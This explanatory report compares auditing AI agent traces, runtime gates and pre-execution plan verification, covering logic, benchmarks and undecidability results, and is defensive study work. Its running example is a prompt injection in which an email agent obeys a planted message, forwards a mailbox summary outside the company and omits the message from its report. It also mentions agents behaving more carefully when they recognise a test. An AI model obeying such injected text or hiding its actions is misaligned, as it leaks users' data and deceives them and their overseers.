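# Checking an AI agent's trace after it acts versus verifying its plan before it acts

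## What is the difference between checking a trace, a plan and a pending action?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools over several steps. A tool is an outside function, such as one that reads a mailbox, deletes a file or pays an invoice, and a tool call is one request to such a function. Whoever runs an agent needs a way to tell whether it follows the rules. Trace analysis means examining the trace, the ordered record of a run, after the run has ended. Plan verification means examining the plan, a description of the calls the agent may make, before anything runs. The aim is to show that every run the plan allows will obey the rules.

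Trace analysis takes little computation, but it covers a single run and may come after irreversible damage. Plan verification can prevent the damage and cover every run, but no procedure can give a correct verdict for all possible programs, and the verdict is only as good as the written rules and the description of the tools. A runtime check falls between the two and examines one proposed call just before it executes.

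### How an agent acts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Software around the model assembles a prompt from instructions and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle can run through hundreds of calls before the model returns a final answer.

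The model only produces text, and the harness turns that text into action. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines the harness as all the code that executes between model calls. This separation makes checking possible because the harness can hold a request before executing it and can keep a record of what happened.

A side effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent's own working memory. Overwriting a file has a side effect that matters, while reading one normally doesn't. People often use coding agents for their side effects. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is frequently the code it edits on the user's machine rather than its closing message.

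A trace lists the calls made in one run, with their arguments and results. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) also includes the messages between user and assistant, but not the model's internal reasoning. One reason to examine the trace and not just the answer is that only the trace shows whether the agent had support for its answer. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers questions about code. In one run it searched the files and read them before answering, and in another, with an identical prompt, it gave the identical answer without looking anything up.

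### An example: the forwarded mailbox

The running example comes from Meijer (2025), in *Guardians of the Agents*. A user named Michelle asks an email agent to fetch and summarise her emails. One of the messages in the inbox comes from an attacker. It claims that compliance rules require an external backup of the mailbox, and it instructs the assistant to send a summary to an outside address without asking the user or mentioning the message afterwards. This is a prompt injection: text planted in the data that the model treats as an instruction. The agent obeys, and leaves this trace:

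```
1. fetch_mail()                      -> inbox, with the planted message
2. send_email(to: outside address,
              body: inbox summary)   -> sent
3. answer to Michelle                -> summary, planted message omitted
```

When Michelle reads her summary, she can't tell from it that the attacker already has one too, with details of investment rounds and a regulatory question.

Meijer contrasts this with an agent that must write out its steps before it touches any mail. Summarising becomes a tool of its own, and the plan looks like this:

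```
1. emails  = fetch_mail()
2. summary = summarize_emails(emails)
3. return summary
```

The trace contains the actual messages and recipient, while the plan contains names for values that do not exist yet. If the harness executes only these steps, the planted message may still spoil the summary, but it cannot add a fourth step. The policy, or rule for what behaviour is allowed, is that mailbox contents must not leave the company. In Meijer's more exact version, nothing that `fetch_mail` returns may reach the body of an email to an address outside the company's domain.

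An agent must follow a plan in this sense throughout the run. Many agents also keep a looser kind of plan, a task list that the model revises as it goes. Codex, for example, gives its model a tool for this. Verifying such a list would establish very little, because the agent's next tool call need not follow it.

### Three moments for a check

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, distinguishes checks before, during and after execution. Michelle's mailbox looks different at each stage.

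Before the run, a verifier has the plan, a specification (the policy in a formal language that a machine can check) and some description of what each tool does. It has no emails, so it must reason about anything the mailbox might contain, and its conclusions can therefore cover every possible run of the plan. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) points out that compilers and theorem provers analyse the text of a program and can deduce facts about all its possible executions. Michelle's three-step plan passes because it has no path from the mailbox to an outside recipient. If the attacker had instead hidden the instruction in the description of the mail tool, which the model reads while writing the plan, the plan might include a send step. A verifier of the kind Meijer proposes would then reject the plan before the agent fetched any messages.

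Before the agent acts, every side effect is still preventable, but verifying the plan relies on strong assumptions. A complete plan must exist in advance, which excludes agents that choose each step after reading the last result. The specification has to capture what the company wants, the tools have to behave as described, and the harness has to run the approved plan and nothing else.

Michelle's original agent improvises, so there is no plan to verify in advance. A runtime check can still stop the leak. Schneider describes such checks as automata, which change state as they read the steps of a run, and gives one that forbids sending any message after reading a file. A version for the mailbox starts in the state "no mail read". The call to `fetch_mail` moves it to "mail read", which has no transition for an email to an outside address, so the harness blocks that email when the model requests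 it.

This check used only the trace so far and one proposed call, and it acted before that call took effect, so a trace-based check is not always too late. Meijer calls runtime monitoring reactive because the agent has already retrieved and processed private emails when the monitor steps in. That is true, but Michelle asked for the retrieval and the policy permits it. The objection is stronger against a monitor that follows a log and aborts the run after a bad call, or where harm builds up over several calls that each look acceptable. It is weaker against a gate, a component outside the model that can hold a proposed call until a person or a program approves or refuses it.

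Kekatos and colleagues tested how early such checks would fire by replaying recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, against five general rules such as "no payment without an earlier approval". Among 1,931 successful attacks on an agent running GPT-4o, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4%, at that call in 17.7% and never in 29.9%. A gate with the same rules would therefore have had a chance to block the harmful call in about 70% of the attacks. When a rule fired early, the median lead was only one tool call.

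The rules also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs. The recordings contain no approvals, so the rules in effect flagged every action of a risky type. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules fit for sorting cases for human review, but not for blocking actions. Nobody reran the agents, so what they would have done after a refusal is unknown.

A runtime check cannot account for later steps, so it may approve three harmless calls that leave the agent halfway through a job it has no permitted way to finish. Its effectiveness also depends on where it sits in the system. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* list the classic requirements: the monitor must get control at every event relevant to the policy, be able to block that event, and be protected from tampering. If an agent can also send mail through an unmonitored command line, it can bypass the check without breaking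 any of its rules.

An auditor who checks the trace after the run has the most information but the least power to intervene. The full trace shows the email's actual recipient and text, and step 2 is clearly a violation. The audit can lead to a warning for Michelle, a repaired agent or a new rule for the gate, but it cannot recall the email. The auditor must also assume that the trace is complete and accurate, which means trusting the harness and whoever had access to its records.

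The terminology is unsettled. Dantas and colleagues use "pre-execution" verification to mean checking a whole plan. In the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a "pre-execution" guardrail decides on a single tool call, which this report calls a runtime check. "Runtime verification" is the established name for checking traces against formal rules, though Kekatos and colleagues do it entirely offline, on completed runs. What a checker reads and when it acts are separate choices, and the same rule can be used to audit a finished run or block a pending action.

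People who check an agent themselves face the same choice of when to do it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes how users of its Claude models can approve actions one at a time or use "Plan Mode" to review the agent's plan before it acts.

### Three kinds of policy

When to check an agent against a policy depends partly on the policy's logical form. In the temporal logic notation below, $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some step, now or later". *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) gives the full definitions.

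A prohibition forbids some event $X$ throughout the run:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg X$$

The automaton for the mailbox enforces a slightly richer one, $\mathbf{G}(\mathit{fetch} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg \mathit{sendOutside})$, under which the agent never sends mail outside once it has fetched any. Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. Their distinctive feature, according to *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), is that a violation is "irremediable", meaning that no later step can make the run acceptable once the bad event is in the trace. A runtime check therefore has a definite moment at which to refuse. Rules of the form "no deletion without an earlier approval" are also safety properties, even though Kekatos and colleagues call theirs obligations, because they rule out an event, the unapproved deletion.

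An obligation, in the sense used from here on, requires that some event $Y$ happen eventually:

$$\mathbf{F}\,Y$$

Michelle must at some point receive her summary. No check can report a breach of this requirement halfway through the run, because the summary may still come, and halting the agent would guarantee that it never does. An audit after the run ends can determine whether she received it during that run. If the requirement has a deadline, a check can report a breach once the deadline passes. Schneider makes this point about access to a shared resource: no monitor can enforce "nobody waits forever", whereas "nobody waits longer than a set number of seconds" is a prohibition like any other.

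Confidentiality requires that what an outsider can observe does not depend on a secret. One standard version, which Finkbeiner lists as "observational determinism", compares two runs, $r$ and $s$:

$$\text{for all runs } r, s:\quad \mathit{input}(r) = \mathit{input}(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathit{output}(r) = \mathit{output}(s)\big)$$

Here $\mathit{input}$ is only the public input, and $\mathit{output}$ is what an outsider can observe. Any two runs with the same public input must look the same from outside at every step, even if their secrets differ. Michelle's secret is the content of her mailbox, so information has leaked if different emails would have produced a different outgoing message.

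An information-flow policy can't be checked from a single trace. Schneider explains that whether information flows from one value to another in a given run depends partly on what would have happened in other runs, and a monitor has access to only one run. A plan verifier analyzes all possible runs, so it can at least attempt the check.

The company's rule about mailbox contents is a confidentiality policy, but the automaton enforced a prohibition. Monitors commonly enforce a stricter rule that guarantees nothing leaks, so they also block harmless actions. For example, an agent that has read the inbox would be blocked from writing "lunch is at noon" to an outside caterer, even though the message doesn't depend on anything in the mailbox.

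### Where the research has concentrated

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and included 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. They classified each study by its stage in that process, its formal method and when checking happens. Fifteen studies cover checks before execution, eight cover checks at runtime and six cover checks afterwards. The other nine, mostly surveys and papers on agent design, have no defined time of checking.

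The count overstates how much plan verification there is. Five of the fifteen "before" studies translate ordinary language into logical formulas and check no plan, and most of the fifteen need a finite workflow specified in advance. Of the six "afterwards" studies, four are benchmarks that score agents on test tasks and two use a language model as critic. None of the six checks a trace against a temporal-logic specification the way Kekatos and colleagues later did. The runtime group is the most uniform, since seven of its eight studies are enforcement systems. The groups are not sharply separated, though. The review classifies VerifyLLM, a checker for robots' task plans, under "before" but lists it among the runtime monitors elsewhere.

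Dantas and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. One reviewer did the original screening. When three members of the team later repeated the search and screening, they agreed well but found eleven relevant studies missing from the review, ten of which had appeared before the original search. They also judged three of the included studies, all translation papers from the "before" group, to be outside the review's scope. On a certainty scale borrowed from clinical medicine, seven of the review's nine main claims about the field received the lowest rating, "Very Low", and two received "Moderate".

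## What can a single executed trace show, and what can it not?

A finished trace is a finite list, so a program can always determine whether it satisfies a formal rule, usually by reading the list once.

### Running a rule over a trace

The rule for Michelle's mailbox was that the agent never sends mail outside the company once it has fetched any. The automaton that enforced it during the run had two states and simply refused the forbidden email. An auditor can't refuse anything, so the audit version needs a third state, "violation", which the automaton never leaves:

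| Current state | `fetch_mail` | Email to an outside address | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mail read | Mail read | No mail read | No mail read |
| Mail read | Mail read | Violation | Mail read |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

The checker starts in "no mail read", takes the steps in order and looks each one up in the table. Michelle's three-step plan leaves the clean trace below, and the hijacked agent leaves the violating one:

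```
Clean trace                       Violating trace
(start)            no mail read   (start)                no mail read
fetch_mail         mail read      fetch_mail             mail read
summarize_emails   mail read      send_email (outside)   violation
answer             mail read      answer                 violation
```

The clean trace passes because it ends in a state other than "violation". The other trace fails, and the checker can identify step 2 as the breach. The trace would have passed if the agent had emailed an outside caterer first and fetched the mail afterwards.

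Checking a trace of $n$ steps takes $n$ lookups, and the checker stores only the current state, however long the trace is. Rules such as "no deletion of a file without an earlier approval for that file" need more memory, because the checker keeps one copy of the automaton per file.

Someone must also turn raw calls into the events in the table. For the mailbox this only means comparing the recipient's domain with the company's, but many conditions are vaguer. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) attaches a precondition and a postcondition to each step of an agent's workflow, then examines the recorded run to find the step that violated one. It evaluates precise conditions in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and uses small Python programs to check things such as whether a web address responds. A language model judges conditions that are stated only in ordinary language, and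 this kind of check still finishes but can give a wrong verdict.

A trace also lets us check assumptions that plan verification depends on. Before a run, Wang and colleagues have to assume that a model given what a step requires can deliver what the step promises. Afterwards, they can check whether it did. Plan verification can also depend on tool descriptions, which may be incomplete. Suppose the company's description of its mail tool omits that one internal address forwards to an outside contractor. A verifier that relies on this description will approve a plan that sends mail to that address. If the tool returns the list of final recipients, the contractor appears in the trace.

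### One path through the plan

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) states that runtime verification can give strong guarantees about the run that took place but proves nothing about paths that nobody observed. Each independent yes-or-no branch in a plan, such as whether a message has an attachment, doubles the number of possible paths, so a single trace of a plan with ten such branches covers one of 1,024 paths.

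Koohestani tries to learn more by pooling many traces. A monitor counts how often the agent moves from one state to another and builds a Markov decision process, a model that separates the agent's choices from the chance outcomes of its actions. A model checker then computes quantities such as the highest probability of reaching a successful end. In the worked example, a bug-fixing agent that has formed a hypothesis searches the code base 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%. Such a model can join steps from different runs into a path that no single run took, but it contains no evidence about steps that never occurred. Developers must also define the states by hand. If they group two situations that the agent treats differently into one state, the predictions for both will be inaccurate.

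### Runs that have not ended

A checker that reads a trace while the run continues needs a third verdict besides "satisfied" and "violated", because later steps may still decide the matter:

| Policy | The event has occurred | Not yet, and the run continues | Never, and the run is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: never $X$ | Violated | Open | Satisfied |
| Obligation: eventually $Y$ | Satisfied | Open | Violated |

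Some policies, such as "every request eventually gets a reply", can't be judged satisfied or violated while the run continues. An unanswered request may still get its reply, and a new request may arrive after every reply.

The last column also depends on the auditor knowing that the run is over. If Michelle's trace stops after `fetch_mail`, the agent may have crashed or may be waiting for her to answer a question. Only the crash breaks the obligation to deliver a summary, so a usable log has to mark the end of a run explicitly.

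### Secrets need at least two runs

Confidentiality depends on what would have happened in other runs, so it stays out of reach even when the trace is finished and complete. To put this exactly, let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of all conceivable traces and $S \subseteq \mathcal{T}$ the set of traces that a given agent can produce. An ordinary policy picks out a set $P$ of acceptable traces, and the agent complies when

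$$S \subseteq P$$

A single trace outside $P$ refutes compliance. Clarkson and Schneider (2010) gave the name hyperproperty to policies that judge the whole set at once. A hyperproperty $H$ is a collection of acceptable sets of traces, and the agent complies when

$$S \in H$$

A single trace can't always show whether an agent leaked a secret. For example, suppose two agents each read Michelle's mailbox and then write to an outside caterer. Agent A always writes "lunch is at noon". Agent B writes this only when the mailbox mentions a merger, and otherwise writes "lunch is at one". When the mailbox mentions a merger, the two agents leave identical traces, but only B reveals a secret. A check that examines only this trace must give both agents the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

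A second trace from agent B, with the same public input but no merger news, reveals the leak. Two traces are enough to refute this form of confidentiality, but no number of matching pairs can prove it, because the next pair may differ.

An auditor can create the second trace by rerunning the agent on an altered mailbox. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the two messages may differ for reasons unrelated to the secret. The auditor has to hold the randomness fixed or repeat both runs many times and compare how often each message appears. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) draws the same distinction for reruns in general and warns that exact repetition may be impossible with provider-hosted models.

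### Effects outside the log

Suppose an agent runs a script called `report.py` from the command line. The trace contains the command and whatever the script printed, but if the script also sent an email, the trace has no entry for it. A check of this trace would miss the violation if a rule prohibited the email, and would report a false violation if a rule required it.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a poor audit score alone doesn't show whether the log or the method is at fault. A record can also pass its own integrity checks and still be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then restored each state and let a fixed script continue from it. Restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed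 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers. When this was saved too, all 24 matched the original. The final scores had always matched, so comparing outcomes would not have revealed the omission.

### Inferring violations in runs that did not happen

Predictive analysis can extract more from one trace than the order in which its events happened. Computer scientists developed the technique for concurrent programs, in which several workers act at the same time.

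Two agents might work in parallel on a customer's folder, one copying it to a backup and the other deleting the original. If the trace shows the copy first and the deletion second, it satisfies the rule "no deletion before a backup exists". But if neither agent waited for the other, the deletion could have come first. Predictive analysis looks for such reorderings and accepts one only if every program that could have produced the recorded trace could also have produced the reordered one. Each agent's steps must stay in sequence, and a read must return the same value as in the recording if that value could influence what follows.

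A common method attaches counters to the workers and passes them along with every message or lock. The analysis compares the counters to determine whether one of any two events had to precede the other. If two conflicting events have no forced order, it reports them. This takes little computation but misses some reorderings. An exhaustive search finds more but takes much more computation. Even for data races, where two workers touch the same memory without coordination, the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

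The method is less useful for a single agent that issues one call at a time and waits for the result, because there is nothing to reorder. It also stops where a reordering would change what a model reads. If the deletion comes first, the copying agent receives an error message, and the trace doesn't show how the agent would react. The analysis can still report the premature deletion, because it happens before the agent reads the error. It can't find violations on a branch that depends on a different email, a different user request or a different choice by the model.

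### What many clean traces prove

Since one trace covers so little, the natural remedy is to collect many. How much they prove is a matter of simple probability. Suppose each run violates the policy with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ runs all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

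$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$, and the approximation is good once $n$ reaches a few dozen. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, which still allows about 100 violations in the next 10,000 runs. Lowering the bound to one violation in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 clean runs. For a single clean trace the exact formula gives a bound of 95%, so one clean run rules out only violation rates above 95%.

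The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent draws from the conditions the agent will later face. Three hundred runs on the same ten mailboxes are closer to ten independent observations than to 300. Attackers can also change the conditions, because they choose the inputs. Suppose one mailbox in a thousand contains a planted instruction and the agent always obeys it. The violation rate is then 0.1%, and 300 random runs have a 74% chance of showing no violations. An attacker who emails the instruction to every employee raises the rate to 100% without any change to the agent.

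If the provider replaces the model, or the company rewrites the prompt or a tool, the old traces describe a system that no longer exists. Koohestani raises the same worry about proofs made before deployment, which may stop holding as an agent adapts to its surroundings. The hardest case is an agent that can recognise a test from details such as made-up addresses and acts more carefully when it does. Clean test runs are then weak evidence of how it behaves in service, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

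### Finding the decisive error in a long trace

An automaton can identify the step that broke a written rule. After a failure, people usually want to know something vaguer, which is where the run went wrong. The mistake that led to the violation may have come many steps earlier.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning run in which an agent, at step 73, recorded nightly hotel prices as the price for two nights. Later steps checked the budget and corrected an error in the food and activity costs, but kept the wrong hotel total through to the end. A run can fail this way without any tool call that looks forbidden.

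Most tests of this skill build on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. For each run, human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. A language model judge tries to identify both from the trace. It can read the whole trace at once, go step by step, or repeatedly halve the part of the trace it is searching.

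*AgenTracer* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, without access to a correct solution, named the right agent in about 60% of the automatically designed systems but the right step in only 22%. On the hand-built systems, it found the right step in 3%. Newer models do better. Zhao and colleagues gave eleven models the 126 runs of automatically designed systems, with each step cut to 1,500 characters. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 45%, compared with 12% for random guessing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which they tested separately, scored between 45% and 50%.

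These runs are short, averaging 22 steps. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs from five sources, including coding, travel-planning and web tasks, averaging 156 steps. In half of these runs, at least 48 steps followed the decisive error. Their method first summarises segments of the trace to pick out suspicious steps, then compares the original text of those steps with the instructions the agent had received. This helps to distinguish an agent that made a mistake from one that correctly followed a mistaken instruction.

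| Runs | Judge | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 126 runs (*AgenTracer*) | GPT-4.1 | 22% |
| Who&When, 126 runs (Zhao and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 45% |
| Who&When, all 184 runs (Zhang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five existing methods | 30–36% |
| LongRCA Bench, 1,140 runs (Zhang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same five methods | 3–13% |
| LongRCA Bench, 1,140 runs (Zhang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, their own method | 24% |
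| LongRCA Bench, subset of 200 runs (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol, all six methods | 13–30% |

The drop from Who&When to the longer runs is large, but the tasks also differ, so length may not be the only cause. Near misses are common on the shorter runs. Across all 184 of them, *DeFA* (2026) found that a step-by-step judge picked the exact step in 22–27% of cases, depending on the model, and came within three steps in about 60%.

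*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a different task, in which a judge must give the location of each error in a trace and its category, such as a badly chosen tool or an invented tool result. Four annotators with software engineering experience marked every error in 148 traces from web research and coding tasks, and found 841, or almost six per trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, scored 11% on location and category jointly. Some traces exceeded the models' input limits, so part of the difficulty in 2025 was fitting the trace in.

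People find the task hard too. Zhang and colleagues had 22 student annotators label runs. When several of them labelled the same run, pairs of annotators chose the same step 40% of the time, and 38% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements before the final labels went into the benchmark. A judge that scores 30% is therefore closer to a second human annotator than it may seem, though the 30% and 40% figures come from different samples.

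Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have no single decisive step. Their three experts disagreed about which steps failed in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, one reader may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. When the researchers sampled models several times and compared the answers with those of all three experts, they matched much more closely than older benchmarks had suggested. This helps a developer looking for things to fix, but it helps less when an organisation has to decide who was at fault, because a list of defensible answers doesn't settle the dispute.

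Benchmark scores can also be too high. *Who&When Pro* created 12,326 failures with a known faulty step by replaying successful runs up to some point and then injecting an error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that scores each step in isolation, so it can't compare a step with the rest of the run. It picked the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95% of the runs of another. GPT-4.1, which had no training on the benchmark, found it in 59% of the 311. Models fine-tuned on the labels scored almost 100%, but they had learned to spot where the recorded reasoning stopped, which was a side effect of the injection. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, these models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

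Answers to coarser questions are more reliable. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, human annotators who sorted failures on a software benchmark into categories agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.929 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The best automated judge, GPT-5.2 Codex, had a kappa of 0.833 with the humans, but it could run code and tests in a sandbox, so it had more evidence than the trace alone.

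### Reading a trace does not establish causes

All these scores measure agreement with labels, and in Who&When, TRAIL and LongRCA Bench the labels come from people who read the same traces. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that even a careful reading of a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. Michelle's trace shows a planted message at step 1 and a forbidden email at step 2. The message may have caused the email, but an agent with a faulty instruction to back up every mailbox would leave the same two steps.

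An investigator can test whether the planted message caused the outside email by restoring the agent's state just before step 2, removing the message from what the model sees, and continuing the run several times with a dummy mail tool. If the agent no longer sends the email, the message was the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that used a similar change. The experimenters kept a wrong claim the same word for word and changed only its apparent source, from the model's own thought to a user, a tool or the model's memory. The rate at which models openly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

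Large numbers of traces don't remove the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also examined a corpus of 24,000 runs to find which channel delivers the most successful attacks. The data showed no clear difference between channels after adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour. Responses from outside services accounted for 85% of successful attacks, but 85% of the labelled tasks had been built to use that channel.

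### What trace analysis is good for

A trace is mainly useful for reconstructing an incident. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail without any error message and may just deliver a wrong or unsafe result. In Michelle's case, only the trace can show the company what left the mailbox, when, and to which address.

A trace also helps to assign responsibility. It records which agent made each call and with what arguments, but deciding which agent was at fault takes judgement, and automated judges do only a little better than a simple baseline. The method of Zhang and colleagues named the responsible role in 51% of runs on their full benchmark. Always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task would have scored 40%.

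A trace most influences later runs when it is used to find rules that nobody had thought to write. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes AgentRx, a system that has a language model propose constraints a correct run should satisfy, then tests every step of the trace against them. Wang and colleagues feed the failing step and the broken condition back to a model that revises the workflow. On 50 hard programming problems, this raised the success rate by about 7 percentage points on average. But the revised workflow ran on the same problem that had exposed the flaw, so the gain may not carry over to new problems.

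Michelle's trace shows a missing rule of this kind. The existing policy covers the outgoing email, but the agent also left the planted message out of its summary, which no rule forbade. An auditor who compares the messages in step 1 with the summary in step 3 will notice the omission and can add a rule that every fetched message must appear in the summary.

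## Why can no checker judge every program before it runs?

Because a trace covers only one run, a company might prefer a checker that reads an agent's program beforehand and decides whether any run could break the rules. This is easy for a list of three steps like Michelle's plan. But agents also write programs with loops and conditions, and no checker can give the right verdict on every program in an ordinary programming language. The proof first shows that no program can always tell whether another program will ever stop. It then shows that a checker that could always tell whether a program might send a forbidden email could also be used to tell whether any program will stop.

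### The halting problem

Suppose someone has written a checker, `halts(p, x)`, that reads a program `p` and an input `x` and always reports correctly whether `p` would eventually stop on `x`. A program's text is just data, so a program can take another program's text as input, or even its own. Anyone with this checker could write the following program:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) reports "stops":   loop forever
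    otherwise:                        stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` reports that it stops, and it stops at once if `halts` reports that it never stops. The report is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist. The argument goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

Computer scientists call a question decidable if some procedure always answers it correctly in finite time. Whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops, is undecidable. If a program does halt, we can confirm this by running it until it stops, but no method can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops. If such a method existed, we could use it while also running the program, and one of the two would eventually give the answer, so halting would be decidable.

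### From halting to forbidden emails

Take any program $M$ and any input $w$, and build this plan:

```
1. emails = fetch_mail()
2. simulate M on input w, without access to any tools
3. send_email(to: outside address, body: emails)
```

The simulation cannot send anything, so only step 3 can break the company's rule. The plan reaches step 3 exactly when $M$ stops on $w$, so it is safe exactly when $M$ never stops on $w$. A checker that judged every plan correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, because we could find out whether any $M$ stops on any $w$ by building this plan for them and having the checker judge whether it is safe.

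Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, credits this construction to Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) and adds a version in which nothing is hidden inside $M$. Adapted to the mailbox, it looks like this:

```
emails = fetch_mail()
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...:
    if n is not the sum of two primes:
        send_email(to: outside address, body: emails)
```

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The plan is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in 2026. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so even a long test run would reveal no problem. A proof of the conjecture would show that this plan is safe, but another plan could depend on a different open problem.

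A cautious checker could reject both plans simply because they contain a call that sends mail outside, but it would then reject some safe plans too. The proof rules out only a checker that is right about every plan.

### Rice's theorem and its limits

In 1953 Henry Rice generalised the result from halting to almost anything one might ask about what a program computes. Write $\varphi_p$ for the function that program $p$ computes, which may be undefined on inputs where $p$ never stops. Let $P$ be any set of computable functions of this kind. Rice's theorem is that

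$$\{\,p : \varphi_p \in P\,\} \text{ is decidable only if } P \text{ contains all such functions or none.}$$

The proof reuses the same construction. Suppose the function that is undefined everywhere lies outside $P$ (if it lies inside, swap $P$ and its complement). Choose a function $f$ in $P$, and write a program that first simulates $M$ on $w$ and then computes $f$. If $M$ stops, the program computes $f$ and has the property; otherwise the program is undefined everywhere and lacks the property.

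The theorem covers only properties that depend on the function a program computes. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, calls these properties semantic. He calls a property syntactic if two programs can compute the same function but differ in that property. The number of states in a machine is syntactic, and a checker can count them. A checker can also measure the length of the code or search it for the word `send_email`. Running time is syntactic too, since a slow program and a fast one may return the same results.

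Some syntactic properties are undecidable, however, such as "the program has an even number of characters and stops on every input". If a checker could decide this property, adding a blank space to programs of odd length would let it decide whether any given program stops on every input, which is impossible. Rice's original theorem concerns the values a program returns, while a policy for agents usually concerns actions taken while the program runs, such as sending an email. The mailbox construction covers those actions directly.

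### Rejecting, monitoring and rewriting programs

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares three ways to enforce a policy on a program: using a checker to accept or reject it before it runs, rewriting it before it runs, and monitoring it as it runs.

Static analysis, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs, can enforce exactly the decidable policies. This is true by definition, because the analysis must give a correct answer for every program in finite time. The policy "the program stops within 100 steps" is decidable because a checker can try every input the program could read in 100 steps, but "the program never writes to the boot sector of the disk" is undecidable.

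An execution monitor can enforce the boot-sector rule without predicting what the program will do. It intervenes only when the program is about to write to the boot sector. The gate that blocks Michelle's outgoing email works the same way, and it doesn't have to solve the halting problem.

Monitors also have limits. The kind Schneider describes can use only the steps taken so far, and the run might end at any moment, so the monitor must block any step that would leave the run unacceptable if it ended there. If a rule requires a confirmation after every payment, the run is unacceptable from the payment until the confirmation arrives, so such a monitor would have to block the payment.

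Hamlen and colleagues also let the monitor read the program's text, but require it to decide in finite time at every step. Such a monitor can enforce every policy that static analysis can, because it can run the analysis as soon as the program loads. Earlier work had equated the policies that monitors can enforce with a class called coRE. For each policy in this class, some procedure eventually detects every program that violates the policy. Hamlen and colleagues show that this class is too large, for two reasons.

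A monitor's intervention may itself break the rule. A monitor that can only terminate programs cannot enforce "no program may terminate". A monitor may also detect a violation too late. In the paper's example, a program announces that it has finished with a shared resource, and a service then gives the resource to another program. The announcement should be allowed only if the first program will never use the resource again. A monitor can detect a later use, but by then two programs hold the resource. To catch the violation at the announcement, the monitor would have to predict whether the first program will use the resource later, which is the halting problem again.

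A program rewriter changes the code before it runs. The new program must always obey the policy, and a program that already obeyed it must keep equivalent behaviour. For example, a confidentiality policy might require untrusted programs to behave as if a certain secret file did not exist. No monitor can enforce this policy, but a rewriter can, by changing every request for a folder listing so that the result omits the file. This prevents programs from reacting to the file and leaves the behaviour of those that would have ignored it unchanged, so nobody has to determine which kind a program is.

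| Mechanism | Policies it can enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Exactly the decidable ones | Stops within 100 steps |
| Execution monitor | Those in coRE that a rewriter can also enforce | Never writes to the boot sector |
| Program rewriter | Some inside coRE and some outside it | Behaves as if the secret file did not exist |

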